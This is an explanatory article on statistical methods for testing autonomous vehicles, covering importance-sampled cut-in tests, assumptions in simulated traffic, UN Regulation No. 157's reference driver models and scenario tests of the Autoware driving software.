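Importance sampling cuts the number of tests by drawing cut-ins from a different distribution. Call the recorded distribution f and the staged one f\*, which makes dangerous cut-ins common. Let x stand for the three numbers that describe a cut-in, and let I(x) be 1 if it ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. Then

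γ = ∫ I(x) f(x) dx = ∫ I(x) × [f(x)/f\*(x)] × f\*(x) dx.

Multiplying and dividing by f\* leaves the value unchanged but makes the right-hand side an average over staged cut-ins. Each crash is weighted by f(x)/f\*(x), which is how likely the cut-in is in real traffic divided by how likely it was in the test.

Suppose one cut-in in 10,000 is tight, a tenth of tight cut-ins end in a crash, and other cut-ins never do. The true crash rate is one in 100,000. A tester who makes half of all cut-ins tight will see about 50 crashes in 1,000 tests, an unweighted rate of 5%. Each crash is weighted by the share of cut-ins that are tight on the road divided by the share in the tests, which is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The weighted rate is therefore 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in 100,000, which matches the true rate. Random testing would need about five million cut-ins to produce 50 crashes.

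The method works only if f\* assigns a nonzero probability to every cut-in that could cause a crash under f. If the tester never stages a certain kind of crash, the estimate will omit it, and weighting the other results cannot correct for this.

The ideal f\* would stage only crashes, in their natural proportions. Every test would then have a weight of exactly γ, so one test would be enough to find γ. But constructing that distribution requires already knowing γ. Zhao and colleagues instead approximated it with the cross-entropy method. They simulated 500 cut-ins, shifted the distribution towards the ones that ended in crashes, and repeated the process. This shortened the time to collision but barely changed the gaps, because the car's emergency brake responds to time to collision. When they searched for conflicts, which they define by distance, the method shortened the gaps and barely changed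 the time to collision.

With the staged cut-ins, 4,020 miles of simulated driving estimated the crash rate as precisely as 47.1 million ordinary miles, reducing the distance by a factor of about 11,700. Importance sampling explains only part of this reduction, because the 47.1 million miles include all the uneventful driving between cut-ins, while a staged test lasts a few seconds. The figures for conflicts can be used to separate the two effects. For conflicts, importance sampling reduced the number of cut-ins needed from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16, but the distance fell by a factor of 2,770. Skipping the driving between cut-ins therefore reduced the distance by a factor of about 170. If the crash tests were at least as long as the conflict tests, importance sampling reduced the number of cut-ins needed for the crash estimate by a factor of 70 or more.

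### One adversary at a time

Three numbers are enough for a single cut-in, but a drive along a busy highway involves thousands of decisions by many drivers. The weight of a whole drive is the product of the ratios for all the decisions the tester altered. If 100 altered decisions each have a ratio of 0.5 or 1.5, the product could range from about 10⁻³⁰ to 10¹⁷. A few drives would then dominate the average and make it useless.

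In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021), Feng, Yan and colleagues avoided this problem by altering very few decisions. Their traffic data came from the same Ann Arbor project and from a second one, in which 108 people drove sixteen instrumented Hondas. They kept only highway driving at 20 to 40 metres per second, in daylight and on dry roads. Every second, each background vehicle takes one of 33 actions: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 accelerations from −4 to +2 metres per second squared. The probability of each action matches how often recorded drivers chose it at similar distances and speeds.

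To stage danger, the software goes through these steps every second:

1. For each possible action by each nearby vehicle, it multiplies the chance that a real driver would do it by the estimated chance that it would lead to a crash with the tested car.
2. It adds up these products for each vehicle and selects the vehicle with the largest total. If every total is zero, everyone drives normally.
3. With probability ε, the selected vehicle still picks an action at its recorded frequency. Otherwise, it picks from the dangerous actions, in proportion to the products from step 1.
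4. It multiplies the weight of the test by the natural probability of the chosen action divided by its staged probability.

Suppose ε is 0.5, and the selected driver would naturally cut in once in 10,000 such moments. If cutting in is the only dangerous option, staging raises its probability to just over one half, so a cut-in multiplies the weight by about 0.0002. Any other action multiplies the weight by 2, because staging halves its probability. The remaining uneventful tests therefore also count for the ones that staging replaced.

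The method treats the tested car as a black box, so Step 1 requires a guess about how it will react. Feng and colleagues modelled the car's speed with the IDM rule and its lane changes with a common rule called MOBIL. They altered only five to seven manoeuvres per mile, less than 2% of those made by nearby vehicles.

### From 4.6% of tests to one crash in 1.54 million miles

Two simulated cars were tested over 400-metre stretches. One followed rules based on IDM and MOBIL. The other used a network trained by reinforcement learning and crashed in 4.6% of its staged tests.

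Each test covered 400 metres (0.249 miles), so a crash in 4.6% of tests amounts to one every 5.4 miles. After weighting, the same crashes imply a rate of one every 1.54 million miles.

| Learned car | Crashes per 400-metre test | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|
| Before weighting | 4.6%, or 1 in 22 | 5.4 |
| After weighting | 1 in 6.2 million | 1,540,000 |

The two rates differ by a factor of about 285,000, so the average staged crash counted as 1/285,000 of a real one. The 4.6% overstates the road crash rate by that factor. The unweighted rate isn't a fair way to rank cars either, because it depends on ε and on how well the stand-in drivers predict each car's weaknesses.

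Staging the cut-ins greatly reduced the computing needed. Feng and colleagues needed 23,200 staged tests to estimate the learned car's crash rate to within about 30%, compared with 141 million tests in plain simulated traffic. The rule-based car took 87,400 staged tests instead of 43.9 million.

In ordinary simulated traffic, the learned car followed other vehicles more closely than the rule-based car did, and its times to collision were shorter. Yet it crashed only a third as often as the rule-based car, which had one crash per 513,000 miles. Counting how often each car followed closely would therefore have wrongly ranked the rule-based car as safer. Feng and colleagues don't explain why the learned car crashed less. Perhaps training had made it better at escaping once something went wrong, while the rule-based car relied on a gap that another driver could take away by cutting in.

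Feng and colleagues also compare these results with an average of 479,000 highway miles between crashes for human drivers in the United States. They conclude that the rule-based car is about as safe as a person and that the learned car is safer. That conclusion is too strong, because their tests left out bad weather and errors in detecting other vehicles, whereas the human average includes crashes in rain and darkness and crashes in which drivers failed to see a hazard.

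### Who changed lanes

The figure of 1.54 million miles covers all crashes on the highway, including those in which nobody changed lanes. Feng and colleagues sort all these crashes into five types.

| What happened | Who changed lanes |
|---|---|
| The tested car ran into the back of a background vehicle | Nobody, or the background vehicle just beforehand |
| A background vehicle ran into the back of the tested car | Nobody, or possibly the tested car just beforehand |
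| The tested car sideswiped a background vehicle | The tested car |
| A background vehicle sideswiped the tested car | The background vehicle |
| The two sideswiped each other | Both |

The number of sideswipes the tested car caused by moving over is a starting point for judging how well it changes lanes. Crashes after another vehicle cuts in are harder to count because they fall into two categories. If the other vehicle hits the tested car while moving over, the crash is a sideswipe. If it gets into the lane and the tested car then hits it from behind, the crash is a rear-end collision, the same category as a crash caused by failing to brake in a queue. All the crashes in the study by Zhao and colleagues were rear-end collisions of this kind.

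Some crashes can't be attributed to one driver's mistake. In one staged test, the tested car moved left to avoid a vehicle cutting in from that side, just as that vehicle abandoned the maneuver and went back. A fixed list of test scenarios would probably miss such events, but the weighted total includes them at their estimated natural frequency.

### What "unbiased" means here

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions the estimates would average out to the crash rate in the simulated traffic without staging. Their proof requires only that every action possible in that traffic is also possible in the staged version. Drawing from the recorded frequencies with probability ε guarantees this. They also checked the result by running the learned car through the unstaged traffic. The rates for all five crash types agreed with the weighted estimates to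 within the test's precision of roughly 30%.

None of this tests whether the modeled traffic matches real traffic. In the earlier invented example, suppose that one in 5,000 cut-ins is really tight, not one in 10,000. The true crash rate is then twice as high, but the staged test will still produce 50 crashes, each with the same weight as before, and an estimate of one crash in 100,000. More runs would narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes the Michigan group's later simulator, acknowledges that accurate crash rates depend on traffic that represents real driving.

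An unbiased estimate is correct on average over all runs, but it can also be wrong in nearly every one. Suppose the learned car had a flaw that the stand-in drivers lacked. Step 1 would classify the action that triggers the flaw as harmless, so the action would occur in tests only as often as in ordinary traffic. If the flaw doubled the car's true crash rate, it would add one crash per 6.2 million tests. A run of 23,200 tests would have about a 0.4% chance of including one. The other 99.6% of runs would give half the true rate, with no sign that anything was missing. In a run that did include one, that crash could have a weight near 1 and make the estimate more than 100 times too high.

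For the two cars in the 2021 study, the comparison with plain simulated traffic makes a large hidden flaw of this kind unlikely. But that comparison took more than 100 million tests. Staging is meant to avoid running that many, so testers of a new car usually wouldn't have such a comparison. Feng and colleagues suggest using test results from the car's previous version to build a better stand-in. That should help, except with flaws introduced in the new version.

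### What the traffic models assume about drivers

Zhao and colleagues assume that a driver holds a constant speed after cutting in. Real drivers sometimes cut in and brake, for example to reach an exit, which would make the true risk higher. The tested car cannot steer, which biases the estimate upward, at least for cars that can swerve safely.

The choice of an exponential curve for time to collision may matter more than either. If an exponential and a Pareto distribution have the same average, and the Pareto has a moderately heavier tail (a shape parameter of 0.1), values more than ten times the average are about 12 times as common under the Pareto. The two curves can look nearly identical over most cut-ins and still give different frequencies for the few that cause crashes.

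Feng and colleagues had to make more assumptions, because they simulated whole streams of traffic:

- **No memory.** A driver's next action depends only on the current positions and speeds. Suppose drivers are distracted 1% of the time. If every second is a separate draw, three distracted seconds in a row happen once in a million. If each distraction really lasts three seconds, a given three-second stretch coincides with one about once in 300.
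- **Independent decisions.** All the drivers choose at the same instant, without reacting to one another's choices until the next second.
- **Instant lane changes.** Every lane change takes exactly one second, at constant speed. Real ones usually take several seconds and give more warning, so this assumption probably makes cut-ins too dangerous.
- **Gentle braking.** No background vehicle brakes harder than 4 metres per second squared, about half of what a car can manage on a dry road. This probably makes the vehicle ahead too safe to follow.

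Some of the errors raise the estimated crash rate and others lower it, so nobody can tell from the list whether the final estimate is too high or too low.

The recordings, which include about 14,000 highway lane changes, also have gaps. By the rule of three, a manoeuvre that never appears in them could still occur as often as once in 4,700 lane changes, but the simulated drivers would never perform it. Crashes are far rarer than that, and some may begin with such a manoeuvre.

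Feng and colleagues compared about 20,000 kilometres (12,400 miles) of their simulated traffic with the recordings. The distributions of speed and spacing matched closely, while two established driver models that other researchers had fitted to data from Virginia and Shanghai produced much less natural traffic. This is good evidence about everyday driving, but people crash on highways about once in 479,000 miles, so the comparison couldn't show whether the simulated drivers crash at a human rate.

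### Dense reinforcement learning, 2023

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023), from the same group, replaced the hand-built formula for staging danger with a trained network. The network sets the probability that the selected vehicle makes its dangerous move. Training it is difficult because almost nothing that happens in ordinary traffic affects whether a crash follows. The researchers therefore deleted the moments that made no difference and joined up the rest, which is why they call the method "dense". On a two-lane highway, this removed 95.7% of the episodes completely and 99.8% of all time steps.

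The network earned a higher reward when the final crash estimate was less variable. When it trained on tests it had generated itself, it could increase its reward by avoiding crashes that were hard to estimate. The resulting crash rate was too low, even though the formula for the weights was correct. The researchers solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule that made the dangerous move 1% of the time at critical moments.

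In the basic experiment, a simulated car crashed in 0.32% of staged 400-metre tests. Its crash rate in the plain simulated traffic was 1.58 in 10 million, about 20,000 times lower. Staging cut the number of tests needed from 190 million to 91,000. The 190 million agrees with the formula that Zhao and colleagues used. With 90% confidence and a β of 0.3, the number of tests n is about 30/γ, where γ is the crash rate, and 30 divided by 1.58 in 10 million is 190 million.

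On a three-lane highway, the plain test would have needed only 100 million runs for the same precision. By the same formula, that implies a crash rate nearly twice as high, a difference the paper doesn't discuss. The car and the recorded drivers were the same, so the extra lane must account for most of the increase. A crash rate from this method therefore applies to a particular road as well as a particular car.

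In this paper, Feng and colleagues define "unbiased" precisely, as having the same expected value as plain simulated traffic, and prove that their method meets the definition. They also write that, because that traffic is based on recorded driving, results from it "can represent the safety performance of AVs in the real world". This claim depends on all the assumptions about drivers.

They also drove a real car on two test tracks while virtual vehicles surrounded it, and obtained crash rates after 156 and 117 tests. Ordinary testing would have taken more than 20 million. To make this practical, they replaced the naturalistic traffic with simpler drivers that followed IDM and MOBIL with some randomness. The track results show that the technique works with a physical car, but the rates are a poor guide to crash risk among real drivers.

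### Attempts to correct the traffic

Doubts about the recordings date back to at least 2020, when *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios* argued that a test would omit any dangerous pattern missing from its data. Later work has mostly tried to make the simulated drivers crash as often as real ones.

Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* that simulated vehicles that keep even slightly further apart than real ones can crash too seldom, which makes a tested car look safer than it is. Their own traffic model, a network trained on recordings from an Ann Arbor roundabout, produced far too many crashes. They added a second network that corrects dangerous moves before they lead to a collision, but lets a small share through. They adjusted that share until the simulated crashes matched the real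 roundabout's in frequency and type.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, criticise this sort of repair because the share let through changes the crash rate by several orders of magnitude. They would prefer drivers whose extreme behaviour is realistic to begin with. In their approach, a network predicts a vehicle's average acceleration and the likely spread around it, and a formula then gives the share δ of moments in which the true acceleration is more than σ spreads away from the prediction:

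δ = (1 + σ/a)^(1/k),

where a is positive, k is negative, and both come from the recordings. As σ grows, δ falls much more slowly than under the familiar bell curve. Chen and colleagues report that the bell curve understates deviations of more than five spreads by a factor of about 71,000 on average, and that simulations with their formula produce realistic crash rates without any correction afterwards.

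The factor of 71,000 probably overstates the problem. Under a normal distribution, a value more than five standard deviations from the average occurs about once in 1.7 million moments. Multiplying that rate by 71,000 gives about 4%, which is roughly the most that any distribution can have that far out (1/5²) if the network predicts averages and standard deviations correctly. For one dataset, MicroSimACC, the fitted formula gives 21%, so the network must have predicted standard deviations that were too small. Some of the "extreme" behaviour was therefore ordinary driving that the network had predicted badly. The general warning about tails still holds, and it applies to the exponential curve that Zhao and colleagues chose, although neither they nor the 2021 study used a normal distribution for drivers.

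Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, measure what fraction of all possible situations would end in a crash, counting likely and unlikely ones equally, instead of estimating an absolute crash rate. They argue that nobody can collect enough driving data to know how likely every dangerous situation is. They calculate that this fraction should rank very safe vehicles in roughly the same order as crash rates would, but it can't be converted into crashes per mile. The ranking could also mislead when cars have different weaknesses, because a car that fails in a few common situations may score better than one that fails in many situations that almost never arise.

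The Michigan group has since conceded, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), that even traffic that reproduces normal driving may not produce crashes at the real rate. They therefore give each simulated driver a small chance, at each step, of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for some length of time. This also partly fixes the 2021 model's lack of memory. They then adjust the probabilities of different errors until the mix of crash types resembles the official statistics.

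The adjustment assumes that crashes increase in proportion to errors. This assumption fails when a crash requires two mistakes, such as one driver cutting in without looking while the driver behind isn't paying attention. Doubling both kinds of error would then quadruple the crashes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption holds only for small changes, so they change a probability by at most a factor of two in each round and rerun the simulation before the next.

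In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that the adjusted traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles in a simulated town, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. They then used this traffic to test Autoware, an open-source driving system. The close match is less impressive than it looks, because they had tuned the traffic to crash statistics. A correct total could also hide too many crashes of one kind and too few of another, although they compared crash types too. The records also describe people driving among other people, and drivers may treat an automated car differently, as some did in the experiment by Scarì and colleagues.

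## The cut-in test in UN Regulation No. 157

The Michigan studies estimate how often a vehicle will crash. A regulator also has to decide which crashes the vehicle should have avoided, since no vehicle can avoid every car that swerves into its path. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) uses a simulated human driver to make that decision. The regulation covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car along a motorway without input from the driver, who must take over when asked. The system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". A collision after a cut-in is preventable if a competent and careful human driver would have avoided it.

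The regulation took effect in January 2021, and United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to it. At first it limited these systems to 60 km/h and a single lane. An amendment in force since January 2023 allows speeds of up to 130 km/h and automated lane changes.

### How the simulated driver reacts

An annex to the regulation describes two reference driver models, simulated drivers that serve as benchmarks. A tester puts one through the same cut-in as the automated vehicle. A collision in that cut-in is considered preventable if the simulated driver avoids crashing, and unpreventable otherwise.

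Performance model 1 can brake but not steer, and it reacts in this order:

1. It ignores the other car's sideways movement until the car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, because drivers often wander that far.
2. It takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk.
3. It takes another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds.
4. Its braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared (m/s²). It can reach 0.85 g once the other car is fully in front.

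Performance model 2, the fuzzy safety model, is meant to anticipate danger by checking whether the other car's sideways movement could bring it into the tested vehicle's path. It grades the danger on a scale from 0 to 1 rather than as a yes or no. Braking starts after 0.75 seconds, at up to 4 m/s² for a developing risk and up to 6 m/s² for an imminent one.

The main text of the regulation also has a formula for cut-ins. The system must avoid a collision if

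time to collision > closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

at the moment when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. The first term is the time to collision needed to remove the closing speed by braking at 6 m/s², and the 0.35 seconds allow for a delay before braking. The formula applies only if the other car is slower, holds its speed, and has been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds.

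### One cut-in, three verdicts

Suppose the tested vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and a car doing 10 metres per second moves into its lane, drifting sideways at a steady 1 metre per second. The gap shrinks by 10 metres every second. From the moment model 1 notices the drift, it uses up the gap as follows:

| Stage | Time | Gap used |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the risk and moving to the brake | 1.15 s | 11.5 m |
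| Braking builds up | 0.6 s | 5.5 m |
| Full braking at 0.774 g until the speeds match | 1.0 s | 3.9 m |

Model 1 therefore needs a gap of about 21 metres when it detects the drift. With 22 metres, it avoids the other car by a metre, so a collision would count as preventable. With 20 metres, it hits the other car at about 14 km/h, so a collision would count as unpreventable.

The formula gives the opposite answer for the 20-metre cut-in. If the other car's side was 0.8 metres from the lane marking before it moved, its wheel is 0.3 metres over the marking about 0.73 seconds after the driver in model 1 notices the cut-in. The gap is then 12.75 metres and the time to collision is 1.28 seconds. This is above the formula's limit of 1.18 seconds, so the system must avoid the crash.

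Model 2 also avoids the collision. It reacts as soon as the car starts to drift and begins braking with about 16 metres left. Even at its gentler braking rate of 4 m/s², it would need only about 14 metres.

The formula isn't always the stricter test. If the car drifts at half that speed and the gap is 24 metres when model 1 detects the drift, model 1 stops in time. But the gap has shrunk to 9.5 metres by the time the wheel is 0.3 metres over the marking, so the formula no longer requires the system to avoid a collision. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) likewise found that how testers describe a scenario in numbers has different effects depending on the driver model and the test criteria.

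### The Joint Research Centre's comparison

In *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022) compared four models at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre: a simulated driver they built from the formula, model 1, their own fuzzy safety model, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of safe-distance rules from Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye.

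They first simulated cut-ins with every combination of 60 starting gaps and 18 sideways speeds, or 1,080 cases for each pair of vehicle speeds. The formula and model 1 crashed in similar cases. RSS and the fuzzy safety model avoided more of the crashes in which the other car started far ahead and drifted slowly, because they braked before the emergency. RSS also crashed in some cases because it braked. Without braking, the tested vehicle would have passed before the other car reached its lane.

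Mattas and colleagues then simulated the models in 99 severe cut-ins that drones had filmed on German motorways. The human drivers had avoided a crash every time. To check for needless braking, they also ran the models on 243,897 pairs of vehicles that stayed in neighbouring lanes.

| Model | Cut-ins judged preventable, out of 99 | Cut-ins judged unpreventable | Pairs in which it braked with no cut-in |
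|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 85 | 14 | 0 |
| Model 1 | 90 | 9 | 3 |
| RSS | 99 | 0 | 786 |
| Fuzzy safety model | 99 | 0 | 15,782 |

The 99 cut-ins can show that a model is too lenient but not that it is too strict, because a model that classified every collision as preventable would also score 99 out of 99. The neighbouring-lane test partly checks for excessive strictness. In that test, the fuzzy safety model braked in 6.5% of pairs, mostly mildly. The real drivers slowed at some point in 78% of pairs, though often for other reasons. The version in the regulation should brake for fewer cars, because it assumes comfortable braking of 4 m/s², whereas Mattas and colleagues used 3 m/s².

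Their version of model 1 may also have been slower than the regulation's. It counted a risk as perceived only after the other car had drifted a further 0.72 metres, whereas the 2023 text allows 0.4 seconds for this. The two delays are equal when the car moves sideways at 1.8 metres per second. At 1 metre per second, their version brakes about a third of a second later than the regulation's, so some of the nine "unpreventable" cut-ins may result from this choice.

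### The same collisions, different failure rates

Imagine an automated vehicle that crashes in the 14 cut-ins that the formula judged unpreventable and avoids the other 85. Suppose also that model 1's nine unpreventable cut-ins are among those 14. If the failure rate is the share of preventable cut-ins that end in a collision, it depends entirely on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | Preventable cut-ins | Collisions that count | Failure rate |
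|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| Model 1 | 90 | 5 | 5.6% |
| RSS or fuzzy safety model | 99 | 14 | 14.1% |

A manufacturer could truthfully report that a vehicle had no preventable collisions even if it crashed in one in seven severe cut-ins, all of which human drivers had handled without crashing.

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested the regulation's two reference driver models on 38 near-crashes from a large American study of everyday driving, replacing the human driver's braking with each model's response. Model 1 crashed three times, which is 7.9% of all 38 events, 8.8% of the 34 in which it braked, or 12.5% of the 24 in which a driver who did nothing would have crashed. The last figure is the best measure of its ability to avoid crashes, because the other 14 events needed no reaction.

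Model 1 typically braked half a second later than the human driver. It crashed three times, each time when the other car moved sideways quickly, because its reaction time stays the same however urgent the situation. The fuzzy safety model had no crashes and typically braked 0.7 seconds earlier than the human. In one event it braked for a car still two lanes away.

The comparison somewhat favours the human drivers, because Olleja and colleagues excluded crashes. But there were only three among the original 685 events.

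### Does the benchmark excuse avoidable crashes?

A reference driver gives manufacturers a clear target and authorities a repeatable test, without prescribing how the vehicle should drive. A maximum crash rate would be closer to what the public cares about, but it is very hard to prove that a vehicle meets one before it goes on sale. Mattas and colleagues cite an estimate that 100 automated cars would have to drive day and night for about 225 years to show that they were safer than human drivers.

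The objection is that model 1 covers only what a driver can do once an emergency has begun. A defensive driver who sees a car edging towards the lane slows down early and may never need to brake hard. In every cut-in that the formula or model 1 classified as unpreventable, the real driver had braked at no more than 3 m/s², less than half of model 1's maximum. Mattas and colleagues warn that such benchmarks could allow vehicles that are less safe than human drivers onto the road.

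The regulation partly addresses this objection. It requires systems to anticipate risks from cars cutting in, and to avoid any collision they can safely avoid without causing another. Under its annex, automated vehicles should also prevent some collisions that a human could not. Calling a collision "unpreventable" therefore does not fully excuse it, but these broader duties are harder to test than a gap of 21 metres.

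A benchmark can also be too careful. Olleja and colleagues describe a car that wobbles in its lane, then suddenly swerves into the automated vehicle's lane a second or two later. The fuzzy safety model might avoid a crash only because it had already slowed for the wobble, which a competent driver would have ignored. The automated vehicle would then fail the test because of a collision that no reasonable driver could have prevented.

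This is a real weakness, but the evidence against model 1 is stronger, because model 1 crashed in situations where ordinary drivers did not. The annex offers both models as guidance without ranking them, so the objection still applies to any approval that relies on model 1 alone. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) suggests a less abrupt boundary between preventable and unpreventable collisions. Its method would estimate the probability that a skilled and attentive driver avoids each collision, and count the collision as preventable if that probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

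### When the automated vehicle changes lanes

The 2023 amendment also covers the reverse case, in which the automated vehicle moves in front of another vehicle. The automated vehicle may change lanes only for a reason, such as overtaking a slower vehicle, and must signal throughout. It may start only if the space it needs is expected to stay free until it has finished. It may also abandon the manoeuvre and return to its lane, so an abandoned lane change is not in itself a failure.

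The central requirement is that a faster vehicle approaching in the new lane must never have to brake harder than 3 m/s² to keep a gap of at least the distance the automated vehicle travels in one second. The calculation assumes that the approaching driver starts braking 0.4 seconds after the automated vehicle's wheel crosses the lane marking. The delay is 1.4 seconds if the automated vehicle had not already been moving sideways in full view of the approaching vehicle for at least a second.

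Take an automated car at 100 km/h and another approaching at 130 km/h, a closing speed of 8.3 metres per second. With the shorter delay, the required gap is

8.3 × 0.4 + 8.3² / (2 × 3) + 27.8 ≈ 43 metres,

where 27.8 metres is how far the automated car travels in one second. With the longer delay, the gap is 51 metres.

If the sensors detect no vehicle behind, the system must assume that one is approaching from just beyond their range at 30 km/h over the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. On a road with a 130 km/h limit, the same car's sensors would need to detect vehicles about 81 metres behind it.

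The lane changes these rules allow are much gentler than the cut-ins that the regulation expects an automated vehicle to handle without crashing. In the 20-metre example, the gap was about 16 metres when the other car's wheel reached the lane marking. An automated vehicle making the same move would have needed a gap of at least 31 metres.

The rules are looser when the driver has failed to take over and the system is bringing the car to a safe stop. The lane change is then allowed to make the vehicle behind brake at up to 3.7 m/s², and the required distance falls to half a second of travel if the car is moving towards a slower lane or the hard shoulder. Systems that operate above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes in this situation. The regulation sets a minimum gap and a maximum braking level for each lane change, but it sets no maximum collision rate.

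### The wider regulation, No. 185

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved rules for automated driving systems in general, including fully driverless vehicles. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected them to take effect in about a month. But under the treaty notification the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, countries have six months to object to Regulation No. 185. It will become binding only if no more than a fifth of the parties object, and no earlier than late January 2027.

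Regulation No. 185 requires automated vehicles to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, but it sets no numerical crash rate. Manufacturers must support their claim to meet this standard with simulations, track tests and road trials, and must keep monitoring their vehicles after sale. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules rely more on manufacturers' safety management, safety arguments and post-sale monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

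The choice of benchmark also remains open. Under wording proposed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the careful driver is a general concept, manufacturers would be asked to explain how they apply it, and no single approach is presumed to be better. So one manufacturer could use model 1 and another the fuzzy safety model, and they could report different failure rates for vehicles that drive identically.

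## Autoware in simulation and on the Mcity test track, 2025

UN Regulation No. 157 uses a simulated careful driver to decide which collisions should count against a vehicle. University of Michigan researchers make a similar decision by calculating how hard the vehicle would have had to brake. In May 2025, Liu and colleagues applied this method to Autoware.Universe, the latest version of an open-source driving system, without using knowledge of how the software works. In simulation, the software failed 14 of 46 cut-in cases and, in a separate test, crashed about once every 332 miles in town traffic. The researchers also drove a real car running Autoware at Mcity, the university's test track, which is laid out like a small town.

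### Sorting cut-ins by the braking they demand

The first of the two simulated tests works like a driving-licence exam. It covers 14 situations, each with dozens of versions, called cases. Two numbers define a cut-in case: the gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds when the background vehicle starts to move over. The background vehicle then changes lanes at a constant speed, whatever the tested vehicle does.

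To find realistic values, Liu and colleagues extracted 11,701 cut-ins from Argoverse 2, a public collection of recorded traffic. For each combination of gap and speed, they calculated the gentlest braking that would avoid a collision. In its simplest form, that is

(closing speed)² / (2 × gap).

They then compared the result with how hard the recorded drivers braked during cut-ins. The table uses the limits that Liu and colleagues published in October 2026, with an example for two cars closing at 3 metres per second.

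| Level | Braking needed (m/s²) | Recorded drivers who braked this hard | Example gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Under 0.27 | About 20% | 20 m |
| Low risk | 0.27 to 1.96 | About 70% | 3 m |
| Medium risk | 1.96 to 4.41 | About 9% | 1.5 m |
| High risk | 4.41 to 7.06 | About 1% | 1 m |
| Impossible | Over 7.06 | Beyond the tyres' assumed grip | 0.5 m |

The test leaves out trivial cases, which need little or no response, and impossible ones, which no software could pass. It samples cases from the other three levels, most densely from the high-risk level.

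The limit for impossible cases assumes that braking starts immediately. A 1-metre gap closing at 3 metres per second would be gone in a third of a second, but both of the UN regulation's simulated drivers take at least 0.75 seconds to start braking. Some collisions counted as failures here might therefore be unpreventable under the regulation.

### One collision in three runs

Liu and colleagues ran each case three times because the software and the test system both vary a little from run to run. A single collision fails the case, and a single failed case fails the whole situation. The rule is strict because the test is meant to show that a vehicle can handle a situation reliably, and a vehicle that crashes in one of three attempts can't. The test can still miss some weaknesses, since a vehicle with a 10% chance of colliding in each run of a case would still pass that case 73% of the time.

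In May 2025, Autoware failed 14 of 46 cut-in cases (30%). It failed none of the 40 cases in which it had to enter a roundabout and could choose when to go, but 55 of 74 (74%) in which another vehicle entered the roundabout in front of it. Entering a roundabout is easier than merging onto a motorway in one respect, because the car can stop at the line and wait for a gap.

The 30% is the share of cases that failed, not the share of runs. The 14 failed cases could have involved from 14 to 42 collisions in 138 runs, so the collision rate per run was between 10% and 30%.

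### Why 30% is not a road crash rate

The 46 cases are spread across the range of possible cut-ins and don't reflect how often each kind occurs. In the October 2026 version of the test, at least 43 of the 108 cut-in runs were high-risk, although only about 1% of the recorded drivers had braked that hard.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the 46 cases were 20 high-risk, 16 medium-risk and 10 low-risk, and the software failed half of the high-risk cases, a quarter of the medium-risk ones and none of the low-risk ones, for a total of 14 failures (30%). If 1% of cut-ins on the road were high-risk and 9% were medium-risk, matching the drivers' braking, the software would crash in about 2.8% of them (half of 1% plus a quarter of 9%). If all 14 failures were high-risk cases, the crash rate on the road would be 0.7%.

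Neither figure would be a rate per mile, which also depends on how often other drivers cut in. Leaving out the impossible cases has the opposite effect, because such cut-ins do cause crashes on the road.

Liu and colleagues write in their October 2026 account of the method that the test is designed to certify that a vehicle can handle a situation at a stated level of confidence, such as 95%, and not to estimate a crash rate. That confidence level depends on the assumption that a vehicle that passes one case will probably pass others with similar gaps and speeds. Passing a harder case is taken as evidence about a smaller range of similar cases.

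### Different failures in October 2026

Liu and colleagues repeated the scenario test for the 2026 version. The software again passed 6 of the 14 situations, but not the same six. The May column below gives the share of cases that failed, and the October column gives the share of individual runs that ended in a collision.

| Situation | May 2025, failed cases | October 2026, runs with a collision |
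|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 14 of 46 (30%) | 0 of 108 |
| Another vehicle drifts out of the next lane | 7 of 46 (15%) | 0 of 108 |
| Tested vehicle enters a roundabout | 0 of 40 | 8 of 120 (7%) |
| Another vehicle enters a roundabout in front | 55 of 74 (74%) | 102 of 222 (46%) |
| Tested vehicle turns left across traffic | 0 of 53 | 7 of 273 (3%) |

The paper doesn't explain the changes. The eight roundabout collisions came from four of the 40 cases, and the rise from zero failed cases to four could be chance (p ≈ 0.12, Fisher's exact test). The fall in cut-in failures from 14 of 46 to none of 36 is much too large to be chance. The 2026 test used a different set of cut-in cases, and the software or the way each case began may also have changed.

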